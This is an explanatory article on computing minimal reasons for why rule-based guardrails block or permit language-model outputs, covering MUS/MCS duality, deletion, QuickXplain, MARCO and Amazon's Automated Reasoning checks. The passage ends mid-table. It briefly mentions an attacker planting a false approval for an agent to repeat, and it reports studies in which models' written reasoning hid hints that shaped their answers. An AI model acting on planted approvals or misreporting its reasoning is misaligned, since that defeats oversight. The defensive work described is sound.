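# Explaining why a rule-based guardrail blocked or permitted a language model's output

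## What a rule layer decides and what counts as a reason

A guardrail is a component outside a language model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block, flag or permit them. Companies put guardrails around chatbots, which answer in text, and around agents, which also use software tools to send emails, change bookings or move money. Many guardrails are trained models that score a text as safe or unsafe. Others use explicit rules, such as an airline's refund conditions or an employer's limits on who may send files outside the firm, and these rules determine the decision given the facts. A rule layer is a guardrail, or part of one, that works this way.

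When a decision follows from rules, a program can work out which rules and facts forced it and drop those that made no difference. The methods come from logic-based explanation, a field that developed around machine-learning classifiers. *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026) traces the field's central definition to two independent proposals from 2018 and 2019. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to an agent's blocked tool call, where the audit log should name only the facts that forced the block.

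### From a chatbot's answer to a verdict

A chatbot can get an airline into legal trouble by wrongly telling a customer that a refund is due. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) uses this case to motivate a rule-based check on chatbot answers. Suppose the airline's only rule is that it gives no refunds after 30 days. A customer writes that she bought her ticket 45 days ago, paid by card, and would like her money back. The language model replies, "Yes, we will refund your ticket."

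The rule cannot apply directly to that sentence, because the sentence is a string of words and the rule concerns refunds and days. Grounding turns a text, or an attempted action, into the facts that the rules use. Here it yields three facts: the message promises a refund, the purchase is 45 days old, and the customer paid by card. The rule layer then applies its rule, which for this purpose is to block a message if it promises a refund and the purchase is more than 30 days old. Both conditions hold, so the verdict is "block".

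Systems differ most in how they do the grounding. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that derives its facts from the user's prompt and the model's response, for instance that a request is harmful. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a contract reviewer in which language models answer small questions about a document and a fixed logical formula turns their answers into a verdict. Both depend on a language model reading the text correctly, and if it misreads a fact, any reason based on that fact is wrong too.

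A guardrail that checks tool calls can often take its facts from records instead. The guardrail in *NOMOS* (2026) accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and from the user's own messages. If an attacker plants the sentence "the user has approved this transfer" and the agent repeats it, the guardrail does not treat it as a fact. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) likewise checks each call against a snapshot of the company's database and a log of earlier events. In the refund case, such a system would read the purchase date from the booking and ignore any date the chatbot mentioned.

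A verdict is also separate from the action taken on it. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells the checks that An and colleagues built, and according to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* they run in "detect mode" only. They return findings, and the customer's own application determines whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user a question. *Jev-Guard* (2026) also separates the two steps, because an investigator, for example, may have good reason to save a phishing email. An "unsafe" diagnosis is therefore only a warning, and a separate gate determines whether to allow the action, ask first or block it. Explaining why an output never appeared may thus require explaining both the verdict and the application's response to it.

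### What "why was this blocked?" can mean

An employee who finds that the guardrail has stopped the refund message may be asking any of these questions:

- Which rules and facts force the verdict?
- Why did grounding attribute those facts to the text?
- Why did the model write the text?

The definitions below cover minimal reasons, which answer only the question about rules and facts. For the refund message, the minimal reason includes the 30-day rule, the promise and the 45 days, but not the method of payment.

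The question about grounding matters more when the wording is ambiguous. If the model had written "we'll see what we can do about your refund", a reader could take it as a promise or as a polite delay, and the verdict would depend on that reading. *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Paul, Yu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to separate the two questions in systems where a neural network supplies facts to a logical reasoner. The method first finds a minimal set of facts that forces the reasoner's decision, then explains why the network produced each of those facts.

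In one example, the system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, and has to decide whether the first is greater. The leading 0 of the first number and the leading 1 of the second are enough to show that it isn't, because whatever the other four digits are, the first number is at most 3 and the second is at least 4. The explainer therefore only has to account for how the network read the images of those two digits.

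A guardrail's verdict can be explained in the same order, since nobody needs to know why grounding recorded a card payment that had no effect on it. Explaining the facts that did affect the verdict is much harder when a large language model supplied them. Paul and colleagues worked with small networks that a formal checker can analyse. Marques-Silva reports no observable improvement since 2019 in computing unrestricted explanations of this kind for neural networks, and recent work instead computes explanations that hold only close to the given input.

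The 30-day rule may have played no part in the model's promise of a refund. The model could have learned to make such promises from the customer-service transcripts in its training data, or the customer's phrasing could have prompted it. Sankar and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns "the execution boundary, not the model's reasoning".

Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute, because a fluent account of why it wrote something is weak evidence about what produced the output. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count an explanation as faithful only if it identifies the factors that actually caused the output and correctly describes how they combined. They review evidence that a model's written reasoning often fails this standard. In one experiment, researchers put a hinted answer in the prompt and models usually adopted it,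 but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues note a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem.

### Contradiction as a test for entailment

A set of statements is satisfiable if all of them can be true together, and unsatisfiable if they cannot. Take these four:

1. If a message promises a refund and the purchase is more than 30 days old, the guardrail blocks the message.
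2. This message promises a refund.
3. The purchase is 20 days old.
4. The guardrail does not block this message.

The statements are satisfiable because the rule's condition is false, so statement 4 can be true. Changing 20 days to 45 makes the set unsatisfiable, because the rule then requires a block, which contradicts statement 4.

A set of statements entails another statement if that statement is true in every situation where all the statements in the set are true. When the purchase is 45 days old, the rule and the facts entail "the guardrail blocks this message". Logicians write this as Γ ⊨ φ, where Γ (gamma) is the set and φ (phi) is the conclusion.

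Entailment and contradiction are two views of one relation. If Γ entails φ, no situation makes all of Γ true and φ false, so adding "not φ" to Γ produces an unsatisfiable set. The converse holds too: if Γ together with "not φ" is unsatisfiable, then every situation that makes Γ true must also make φ true. In symbols:

Γ ⊨ φ if and only if Γ ∪ {¬φ} is unsatisfiable.

To find out whether the rules and facts force a block, one can add the statement that the output is not blocked and test for a contradiction. SMT solvers perform this test; they are programs that decide whether a set of logical statements, including statements about numbers, can all be true together. Explaining the block then means finding the source of the contradiction, a problem computer scientists had studied for decades before anyone applied it to guardrails.

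A contradictory set of rules and facts entails every conclusion, because no situation makes all of them true. If grounding reported that the purchase was both 20 and 45 days old, the rules and facts would entail both that the guardrail should block the message and that it should not. To guard against this, An and colleagues first test whether the facts are compatible with the rules, and they label a clash with a separate result, "Impossible".

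### Four definitions

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) divides an unsatisfiable set of statements into a background B, whose statements always stay in force, and a remainder, here called S, whose statements can be removed to restore consistency. For the refund message, we can put the rule and the denial of the block in B, and the three facts (the promise, the 45 days and the card payment) in S.

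A minimal unsatisfiable subset, or MUS, is a part of S that contradicts the background, but would no longer do so if any element were removed. Formally, U ⊆ S is an MUS if B ∪ U is unsatisfiable and B ∪ U′ is satisfiable for every proper subset U′ of U. The refund case has one MUS, {promise, 45 days}. If we added the card payment, the set would still contradict the background but would not be minimal. A solver that finds a contradiction can usually return an unsat core, which is an unsatisfiable subset identified as the source of the contradiction. The core may still contain unnecessary elements like the card payment, and removing them takes further work.

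A minimal correction subset, or MCS, is a subset of S whose removal resolves the conflict, where removing only part of it would not. Formally, C ⊆ S is an MCS if B ∪ (S \ C) is satisfiable, where S \ C is S without C, and B ∪ (S \ C′) is unsatisfiable for every proper subset C′ of C. This example has two, {promise} and {45 days}, because removing either fact resolves the conflict. In both definitions, "minimal" means that no member can be left out, although another set that meets the definition may be smaller.

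The other two definitions describe the decision directly, without using contradictions. Let D be the function that maps a complete list of facts to a verdict, and let x be the list for the current case.

A sufficient reason is a set X of the facts in x such that D(y) = D(x) for *every* list y that agrees with x on X, and no proper subset of X has this property. Given the promise and the 45 days, the rule layer blocks the output whatever the other facts are. Other names for a sufficient reason are "abductive explanation" and "prime implicant".

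A contrastive reason is a set Y of the facts in x such that D(y) ≠ D(x) for *some* list y that agrees with x on everything outside Y, and no proper subset of Y has this property. The 45 days alone are a contrastive reason, because the guardrail would have let the message through if the purchase had been 20 days old.

A sufficient reason covers all possible values of the remaining facts. A contrastive reason guarantees only that at least one change would reverse the decision. Other changes may fail, as when moving the purchase from 45 days ago to 40 leaves the block in place. A contrastive reason also doesn't guarantee that anyone can make the change that works. The customer cannot alter the date she bought her ticket, so this contrastive reason gives her no recourse (a change within her power that would reverse the decision).

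Ignatiev and colleagues proved that the two pairs of definitions coincide when the background contains the decision procedure and the denial of its verdict, and S contains the facts of the case. The minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes) are then the sufficient reasons, and the minimal correction subsets (MCSes) are the contrastive reasons. An engineer can therefore use an existing tool for finding conflicts in a set of constraints, almost unchanged, to explain a guardrail's decisions.

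### The designer's choice of background

The designer of the explanation chooses what goes into B, since logic alone does not determine it, and different choices give different reasons for the same block. In the table, B always includes the denial of the block, and the rest of B varies.

| Also in the background | May appear in the reason | Minimal reason for the block |
|---|---|---|
| The 30-day rule | Facts | The message promises a refund; the purchase is 45 days old |
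| The facts | Rules | The 30-day rule |
| Nothing | Rules and facts | The 30-day rule; the promise; the 45 days |

Arunkumar and colleagues hold the policy fixed and report facts, which suits an auditor who already knows the rulebook. Reporting rules suits the person who maintains the rulebook and wants to know which clause determined the decision. A guardrail can also report a rule without computing any minimal set. The guardrail in *NOMOS* returns the rule that blocked the call and the sentence of the written policy that the rule enforces.

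The explanation leaves out anything in the background, even when the verdict depends on it. Suppose the airline's rule layer contains a definition under which a travel voucher counts as a refund, and the chatbot had offered a voucher. With that definition in B, the reason would still read "promises a refund, 45 days old", and the person checking it would have no way to notice if the definition were wrong. Moving the definition into S would expose it but make the reason longer, and if a designer moved every definition and date calculation there, few people would read the reasons to the end. I know of no formula for choosing what to move, because the choice depends on which statements the reader might reasonably dispute.

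### Three grounds for a permission

When a message goes through, the user sees the same thing whatever the ground for it was. An explanation has to distinguish three.

A checker may be able to prove from the rules that the output complies. Suppose the airline adds a second rule that entitles every customer who cancels within 30 days to a refund. If the chatbot now tells a customer on day 20 that she is entitled to one, the rules and the facts entail that claim, and An and colleagues' checker would return "Valid". Sankar and colleagues similarly require positive grounds before an agent may act. Their system admits a call only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds, no prohibition applies and no part of the evaluation fails. But *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) cautions that compliance with a specified rule does not by itself make the wider activity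 safe. A refund that the rules allow may still go to a fraudster.

A weaker reason for permitting an output is that no blocking rule applies to it. With only the original 30-day rule in place, a refund promise on day 20 passes by default because the rule does not apply, and nothing shows that the customer is owed the money. Arunkumar and colleagues' test policy also permits by default. It has eight blocking rules and a final instruction to allow anything they don't block, so a full reason for a permission has to show that none of the eight applies.

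Some real systems deny a request by default, and others permit it. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) contrasts Cedar, an access-control language, with Gatekeeper, a policy checker for cloud software. Cedar permits a request only if it matches a permit and triggers no prohibition, while Gatekeeper rejects a request only if it matches a violation rule. In Cedar, a missing permit can therefore be the whole reason for a denial.

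A default of "allow" can also hide a failed check. In the system of *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a tool call runs unchanged if no check rejects it, and it also runs if a check crashes. The designers chose this so that bugs in the checks would not block legitimate calls. When the record shows no rejection, a check may therefore have crashed before finishing. Sankar and colleagues' system instead treats an evaluation error as grounds for denial.

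Finally, the rules may be unable to express the output. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* gives the example of a policy on employee benefits and a question about the weather. The policy has no variables for weather, so the checks return "no translations" and the solver has nothing to test. More often, the rules can express only part of an answer. Suppose the airline's chatbot offers a refund that the rules allow and adds a free upgrade. If the rule layer has no variable for upgrades, it can validate the refund but can't reach a verdict on the upgrade. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that a "valid" result covers only the claims that the system translated, and advises developers to treat untranslated content as a warning signal. If an application shows the whole message anyway, it has allowed the upgrade without applying any rule to it, so the solver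 can't supply a reason for that part of the decision.

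## Computing a minimal reason for a blocked refund message

The airline's chatbot broke one rule, so its block had one minimal reason. A message can also break several rules at once, and then the way a program computes the reason affects which of them the reader hears about. Take a shop whose chatbot has drafted the message "you will get a refund". Grounding has produced four facts:

- **late**: the customer asked after the return deadline.
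- **digital**: the product is a download.
- **opened**: the customer has opened it.
- **gold**: the customer is a gold member of the shop's loyalty scheme.

The shop has three rules:

- **R1**: if the request is late, there is no refund.
- **R2**: if the product is digital and opened, there is no refund.
- **R3**: if the customer is a gold member, shipping is free.

The draft's claim that there will be a refund is the fixed background. The other seven statements can be removed, so a reason may contain both facts and rules. Together, the seven contradict the claim, so the rule layer blocks the message.

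### Dropping one statement at a time

Deletion is the most common way to extract a minimal reason, according to *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* (2015). A program removes one statement and uses the solver to check whether the rest still contradict the refund claim. It puts the statement back only if the contradiction disappears, then moves on to the next.

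| Call | Taken out | Still there | Contradiction? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | late | digital, opened, gold, R1, R2, R3 | Yes | Stays out |
| 2 | digital | opened, gold, R1, R2, R3 | No | Goes back |
| 3 | opened | digital, gold, R1, R2, R3 | No | Goes back |
| 4 | gold | digital, opened, R1, R2, R3 | Yes | Stays out |
| 5 | R1 | digital, opened, R2, R3 | Yes | Stays out |
| 6 | R2 | digital, opened, R3 | No | Goes back |
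| 7 | R3 | digital, opened, R2 | Yes | Stays out |

The result is {digital, opened, R2}, because the shop gives no refunds on opened downloads and this customer opened one. If we run the same list backwards, we remove R3 and R2 first. We have to keep R1 because no other rule against refunds remains. We then remove gold, opened and digital, but have to keep late. After seven calls, the result is {late, R1}.

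Both answers are correct, and neither contains an unnecessary statement. The program puts a statement back only when the set without it is satisfiable. Later deletions only shrink that set, and any subset of a satisfiable set is satisfiable, so removing the statement from the final result would make the result satisfiable too.

The order of the list determines which reason the program reports. Five of the seven statements belong to only one of the two reasons. The program drops whichever of these five it tests first, because the other reason is still complete and still produces the contradiction, so it can no longer report the reason that statement belonged to. If the program shuffled the list at random, it would report the lateness three times in five and the opened download twice in five. A notice reading "blocked because the request was late" may therefore depend on the order in which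 someone typed the rules, and a customer who then proves that she asked in time still gets no refund, because she also opened the download.

Each test has to start from the statements that remain after the earlier tests. Testing each statement against the full set, and reporting only those whose removal resolves the contradiction, would report nothing here because the contradiction remains when any single statement is removed.

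Deletion, the standard procedure, takes n solver calls for a set of n removable statements, as *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) notes. A single call can be slow, because deciding whether a Boolean formula is satisfiable is very hard in the worst case. Rules like the shop's are much easier because they are Horn rules, meaning roughly that a list of conditions leads to one conclusion, never to a choice between several. For such rules, *Efficient MUS Enumeration of Horn Formulae with Applications to Axiom Pinpointing* gives a method whose running time grows at most in proportion to the size of the largest reason times the length of the whole rulebook.

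### How reasons and corrections determine each other

Suppose the shop treats its rules as beyond dispute and moves them into the background, so that only facts can appear in a reason. The MUSes are now {late} and {digital, opened}. The MCSes, the minimal sets of facts whose removal ends the contradiction, are {late, digital} and {late, opened}. Removing late alone isn't enough because R2 still applies, and removing digital or opened alone isn't enough because R1 still applies.

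Each of the two lists determines the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any of its members would stop it from being a hitting set. The MCSes are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the MUSes, and vice versa. Raymond Reiter published this duality theorem in 1987, in work on diagnosing faulty systems, and Ignatiev and colleagues used it to link sufficient and contrastive reasons.

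One direction holds because a correction must remove at least one fact from every reason to end the contradiction. It has to remove late from {late} and can remove either fact from {digital, opened}, which gives the two corrections above.

Conversely, a set of facts that forces the block must share a member with every correction. If it shared none with some correction, all its members would be among the facts that remain after that correction, and those facts are consistent with a refund. Late appears in both corrections, so {late} is enough. A set without late must include digital from one correction and opened from the other.

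If the rules can also be removed, the reasons are {late, R1} and {digital, opened, R2}. A minimal correction removes one member from each, so there are 2 × 3 = 6 of them. One is {R1, R2}, which amounts to rewriting the shop's policy.

### QuickXplain

Deleting clauses one at a time is wasteful when a rulebook has a thousand clauses and only two of them matter. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm (2004) instead discards clauses in blocks. It became popular before anyone had published a proof that it works. Rodler provided one in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm* (2020), partly because his students and colleagues found the algorithm hard to follow.

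The algorithm splits the list in two and checks whether the first half alone contradicts the background. If it does, the second half is unnecessary. Otherwise, at least one member of the second half is needed, and the algorithm searches that half in the same way while keeping the first half in place. It then keeps only the needed members of the second half and checks whether they contradict the background without the first half. If they don't, it searches the first half too.

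On the refund case, with the list in its original order, the tests run as follows:

1. The four facts without any rules give no contradiction, so at least one rule matters.
2. The facts with R1 and R2 give a contradiction, so R3 is unnecessary.
3. The facts with R1 alone give a contradiction, so R2 is unnecessary. Since the first test failed without any rule, R1 belongs to the reason.
4. R1 without any facts gives no contradiction, so at least one fact matters.
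5. R1 with late and digital gives a contradiction, so opened and gold are unnecessary.
6. R1 with late gives a contradiction, so digital is unnecessary and late belongs to the reason.

QuickXplain thus returns {late, R1}. Deletion, given the same list in the same order, returned {digital, opened, R2}. Deletion tries to remove earlier statements first, whereas QuickXplain removes later ones when it can.

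QuickXplain takes six tests here and deletion takes seven, and even that small saving disappears if we count the preliminary checks. QuickXplain can save much more on larger sets. If one statement among 1,024 forces the block, deletion needs 1,024 tests, while QuickXplain needs one or two for each of ten halvings, or 10 to 20 in total. When a large share of the statements matter, the halving mostly fails and adds tests. In Rodler's example, QuickXplain takes nine tests to find a three-member reason among eight elements, one more than deletion would take.

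### Surplus statements in a solver's own answer

This extra computation is necessary because the unsat core the solver returns may not be minimal. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) points out that a solver may validly return every statement it received. In the refund case, a core of all seven statements, including the one about free shipping, would be formally correct.

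In practice, many solvers record a proof as they work, and a separate program can discard the statements the proof didn't use. But the solver stops at the first proof it finds, which may use more statements than necessary.

Surplus can also arise when one policy clause becomes several logical statements. *WhyUnsat* (Nieuwenhuis, Oliveras and Rodríguez-Carbonell, 2026) gives an abstract example, adapted here to a shop. Suppose one clause requires both a receipt and the original packaging for a refund. The chatbot's draft promises a refund for an item without its packaging, and a separate record shows that the customer has no receipt. A proof based on the missing receipt uses the clause, the draft and the record, and every step in it is necessary to that proof. But the record is surplus, because the clause and the draft already contradict each other over the packaging.

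WhyUnsat is a tool for explaining why large planning and timetabling problems have no solution. It first trims the solver's proof, repeating this as long as it helps. It then finds a small set of high-level constraints that accounts for the remaining statements, and shows this set to the user as a provisional explanation. Then it runs deletion on those constraints, with many processors testing different ones at once. When one processor finds that a constraint can be removed, the others must restart without it, because it may not be possible to remove two constraints together even if either could be removed alone.

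In one scheduling problem with 200 tasks and about 1.5 million logical clauses, the solver took about 6 seconds to find that no schedule exists. WhyUnsat reported eight constraints after 6.2 seconds: a general description of the problem, the time windows of four tasks, the limits of two machines, and one rule about order. It took another 2.3 seconds to prove that all eight were needed.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues tested three sets of 20 problems each, and the number of unnecessary constraints in the provisional explanations varied widely. The provisional explanation was already minimal in 13 of the 20 timetabling problems but in none of the event-planning problems. Each event-planning explanation listed between 15 and 26 constraints, at least 12 of which were unnecessary.

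The event problems also reproduce the refund example on a realistic scale, because each had at least two independent reasons. WhyUnsat returned a reason with only three constraints in 18 of the 20 cases. An older tool, MUSer2, returned between 11 and 24 constraints on the same problems. It proved each of its sets minimal too, so a minimal reason isn't necessarily short. MUSer2 was also faster, averaging 14 seconds against WhyUnsat's 47, because the large contradictions were easier to prove. The result surprised Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, so they checked it in several independent ways. They suspect that the step that selects high-level constraints leads their tool to the short reasons, but they don't show it.

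### Listing every reason

If one reason can mislead, the obvious remedy is to compute them all. The MARCO algorithm, which Liffiton and Malik (2013), in *Enumerating Infeasibility*, presented, lists MUSes and MCSes as it finds them. It keeps a "map", a second logical formula with one yes-or-no variable for each removable statement. The solutions of that formula are the combinations of statements that the algorithm has not yet covered. It repeats these steps:

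1. Pick an uncovered combination, the seed.
2. If the seed contradicts the background, shrink it to a minimal reason, for example by deletion. Every larger combination that contains this reason is contradictory too, so cross all of them off the map.
3. If the seed is consistent, add statements until any further one would cause a contradiction. The statements left outside form a minimal correction. Every part of the enlarged set is consistent, so cross those parts off.
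4. Stop when the map is empty.

With the shop's rules fixed, there are four facts and 16 combinations. The algorithm starts with all four facts, which are contradictory. Deletion shrinks them to {digital, opened}, and the algorithm excludes every combination containing both from the rest of the search. The next seed could be {late, digital, gold}, which shrinks to {late}. A third seed, {digital, gold}, is consistent, but adding either remaining fact would make it contradictory, so those two facts, {late, opened}, are a correction. The seed {opened, gold} gives the other correction, {late, digital}, in the same way. No combinations remain to check, so the algorithm has found both reasons and both corrections.

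This takes 15 calls to the rule solver in total, compared with 16 for trying every combination. With 30 facts there would be over a billion combinations, so ruling them out in bulk becomes essential.

Even so, the list can be too long. Suppose a message breaks ten unrelated rules, each of which depends on two facts of its own. There are only ten reasons, but a minimal correction must change one fact from each pair, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal corrections. The number of reasons can also grow exponentially. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) tested MARCO and a newer algorithm with a limit of one hour per problem. Both found more than two reasons on 216 Boolean problems, but both completed the list on only 24 of them. *Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) recommends a partial list when a full one is impractical,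 ideally with each further reason taking no longer to find than a single reason would.

A company's refund policy is far smaller than those benchmarks, so I expect a full list is feasible for most guardrails of this kind. CPMpy, a programming library for constraint problems, includes a version of MARCO that accepts fixed background statements, so an engineer doesn't have to write the algorithm from scratch.

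### The smallest or the cheapest reason

A designer who wants to show only one reason may prefer to choose which one. The designer can give each statement a weight, and the method in *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2021) then uses the hitting-set duality to find a reason with the lowest total weight. If every statement has weight 1, the method finds a smallest reason.

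The algorithm collects corrections one by one. In each round, it finds the set of statements with the lowest total weight that includes at least one statement from every correction found so far, then uses the solver to check whether that set is contradictory. If it is, the search ends. If not, the algorithm adds statements until no more can be added without a contradiction, records the statements left out as a new correction, and starts the next round.

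With the shop's rules fixed and all weights equal, the first candidate is the empty set, which is consistent with the refund claim. Enlarging it might give {digital, gold}, so the first correction is {late, opened}. The next candidate must contain late or opened. Suppose it is {opened}, which is also consistent and grows to {opened, gold}, giving the correction {late, digital}. The smallest set that shares an element with both corrections is {late}. It contradicts the refund claim, so the algorithm returns it.

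Every reason must hit every correction, including those found so far, and the algorithm already has the set with the lowest total weight that hits those. No other reason can have a lower total weight, so the algorithm can safely stop without listing all the reasons.

The designer can influence which reason is chosen by giving each fact a weight. If the shop's delivery dates are often wrong, the shop could set the weight of late to 3 and leave the other facts at 1. The reason with the lowest total weight then becomes {digital, opened}, with a total of 2.

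In theory, this search is considerably harder than finding just any minimal reason. Deciding whether there is a contradictory subset whose total weight is at most k is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. A correct guess for a problem in NP is quick to check, but here one must still show that no situation makes every member of the guessed subset true, which can itself be hard. This classification describes the worst case as problems grow, so it is a poor guide to how hard the search is for a shop with a few dozen rules.

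### Shrinking with a language model

In *Large Language Models for Safe Minimization* (ICSE 2025), Yadavally, Rong and colleagues tested whether language models can do the shrinking themselves. They gave four models 388 contradictory sets of constraints on text strings, taken from programming exercises, and asked for a smaller set that was still contradictory. On a single attempt, the returned set was not contradictory in 52.6% of cases for GPT-3.5, 19.3% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 18.6% for GPT-4 and about 12% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A guardrail that relied on such answers would regularly give reasons that don't force the decision.

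The SafeMin system therefore takes five candidates from the model and uses an SMT solver to reject any that are satisfiable. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one candidate passed in 94.3% of cases. That rate is not very informative by itself, because a mechanical search that removed only about 6% of the constraints still reached 92.3%. It is easy to keep a contradiction when nearly all the constraints remain. Claude's successful candidates, however, dropped 83% of the constraints on average. In 62.9% of all cases its answer was exactly minimal, and in the others deletion could complete the minimization from a much shorter list.

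Yadavally and colleagues also report that SafeMin found 42.9% more distinct minimal sets than the solver alone, 523 against 366. But the solver ran only once on each problem, while SafeMin had five candidates. When they ran the solver five times with different random seeds, it found 887 sets. For a designer who wants more than one reason, rerunning the solver with the statements shuffled seems better than using SafeMin.

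All four models are old. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested later ones, including OpenAI's o3, and found that they were good at spotting small, local contradictions but struggled with those that emerged only from many constraints together. Contradictions in refund rules are mostly small and local, so a current model would probably find them. Checking its answer with a solver takes little compute, though, and can prove that the reason is correct.

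### From a reason to a repair

A minimal reason proves that its members cannot all hold alongside the background, but it does not show which of them should be changed. *From Errors to Proofs* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to decide this. The model first translates a problem into formal constraints. If they are contradictory, a solver extracts a minimal contradictory set, and the system asks the model to determine whether one of these constraints misstates the problem and needs correcting, or whether all of them are faithful and the problem has no solution. A shop could likewise check whether R2 and the product record are correct whenever a block looks wrong.

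In *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026) assume that the law is right and look for facts to change. Their system covers 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. A language model translates the relevant statutes and the facts of each case into statements for Z3, an SMT solver. The system then adds the statement that there is no penalty and tests for a contradiction, as in the airline example.

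In one case an insurer's own capital was 111% of its risk capital. Ratios from 50% up to 150% put an insurer at level 3 of the statutory scale, where it must take several corrective measures. This company had submitted an improvement plan but had not carried it out. The core contained the rules on capital levels, penalties and level 3 measures. Hsia and colleagues call this core minimal, but Z3 guarantees minimal cores only if the user turns that option on.

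The system then keeps the law fixed and uses Z3 to change as few facts as possible. This produces a smallest correction, which changes "improvement plan executed" from false to true.

The formulas that Hsia and colleagues publish show that this advice is incomplete. Level 3 also requires the removal of a person and an approval concerning assets. The case description mentions neither, so Z3 can assume that both happened without counting either as a change. If they didn't, carrying out the plan would not end the penalty. The formulas also allow another repair that changes only one fact. Raising the company's own capital from 111 to 200 would move it to level 1, where none of these measures apply. An optimiser that returns one smallest correction picks one of these two repairs, just as deletion picked one of the shop's two reasons.

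The language model wrote correct formulas for 86.2% of the cases, taking 37 seconds on average. Once all the cases had correct formulas, the solver found a repair, or showed that none existed, in about 0.004 seconds. Hsia and colleagues report 100% accuracy for this step, against 33.3% for a language model working without a solver. The solver's own results served as the answer key, so the 33.3% is more informative than the 100%. The model working alone declared 50 of the 63 repairable cases impossible to repair.

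### Why a smaller reason can be harder to follow

Counting statements is a crude measure of how easy a reason is to understand. {late, R1} is shorter than {digital, opened, R2}, but "late" may depend on a calculation with a delivery date, a 14-day limit and two public holidays, whereas the customer knows whether she opened the download. If the designer had entered the date, limit and holidays as separate statements, the lateness reason would be the longer one.

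Researchers who explain logic puzzles have faced the same problem. *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020) breaks a solution into a sequence of small inferences, each of which uses a few facts and rules to establish something new that later steps can use. For the refund message, one step would derive "late" from the dates and another would derive "no refund" from "late". To favour simple steps, Gamba and colleagues give each statement a penalty. In one of their examples, each rule has a penalty of 60 or 100 and each established fact has a penalty of 1, so the search chooses many established facts over one additional rule.

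*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025) gives a Sudoku example with two explanations for the same 6. One uses four filled-in cells and three constraints, while the other uses eight filled-in cells and one constraint. The second has nine items rather than seven, but it is easier to follow because the reader only has to see that the other eight digits are already taken.

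They then had 30 people compare pairs of explanations and learned each person's costs from their answers. On a new puzzle, each participant chose between the smallest explanation and the one selected using their own costs. After 10 comparisons, people preferred the smallest explanation by 52% to 25%. After 30, they chose the personalised explanation 71% of the time and the smallest 11%, with the rest indifferent. Foschini and colleagues measured which explanation people preferred, but did not test whether people understood it better or could use it to solve the next step themselves.

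## Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks: citing the rules behind a verdict

The shop's rules and facts were already in logical form, but a company usually starts with a policy document and a chatbot that answers in sentences. It has to translate both into logic before a solver can find any contradiction. Automated Reasoning checks, the AWS service that An and colleagues built, uses language models for both translations and an SMT solver to determine the verdict. It translates the policy once, in advance, and each answer as it arrives.

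### Turning a policy document into rules

The service first splits the document into passages. A language model picks out the statements in each passage that have a definite logical meaning, and writes variables and rules for them in SMT-LIB, a standard language for SMT solvers. If a rule is malformed, the model receives the error and corrects the rule. Two passages may use different names for the same thing, so the service then compares the variables by meaning, merges those that match and drops duplicate rules.

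In an example from AWS, one rule makes full-time employees eligible for parental leave after more than 12 months of service. The rule uses three variables: whether the employee is full-time, the months of service, and whether the employee is eligible. Each variable has an English description, which the translator uses to match a customer's words to the variable. If the months-of-service variable is described only as "How long the employee has worked", the translator may not record "2 years" as 24.

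A long document produces more rules than most people would want to check. An and colleagues ran the process on 274 pages and got 1,467 rules over 1,968 variables. If one of those rules is wrong, the service can give a wrong verdict and cite that rule for it, even if every logical step is correct.

The service therefore offers several ways to vet the rules. An automatic check looks for contradictory rules and unused variables. People who don't read SMT-LIB can review the rules in English. These English versions come from fixed templates because a language model might misstate the rules. The solver can also generate test cases and compute their results directly from the rules. This involves no translation of text, so a surprising result points to a faulty rule. AWS also provides a report that links each rule to the sentences in the document that support it, so a reader can trace a cited rule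 back to the written policy.

### From an answer to a finding

When the chatbot answers a question, the grounding step described above translates the exchange into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. The question usually supplies the premise and the answer the conclusion, but a single sentence can contain both. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50, and the conclusion is that she may enter.

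Translation is the step most likely to go wrong, so three language models translate the same text separately. The solver then gives each pair a confidence score, the share of the three translations that entail "if P, then C". It leaves out any translation that makes P impossible, because "if P, then C" would then hold for any C. By default, all three translations must support a pair before the service judges it.

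The solver then tests each pair against the rules, labeled M in the table. The service checks the conditions in this order and reports the first that applies.

| Finding | Condition | What the service returns |
|---|---|---|
| Too Complex | The text or its translation is too long | No explanation |
| Translation Ambiguous | Too few translations agree | Two translations, and a situation that is possible under only one of them |
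| No Translations | The policy's variables cannot express the text | The untranslated passages |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The conflicting rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | The rules that contradict the claim |
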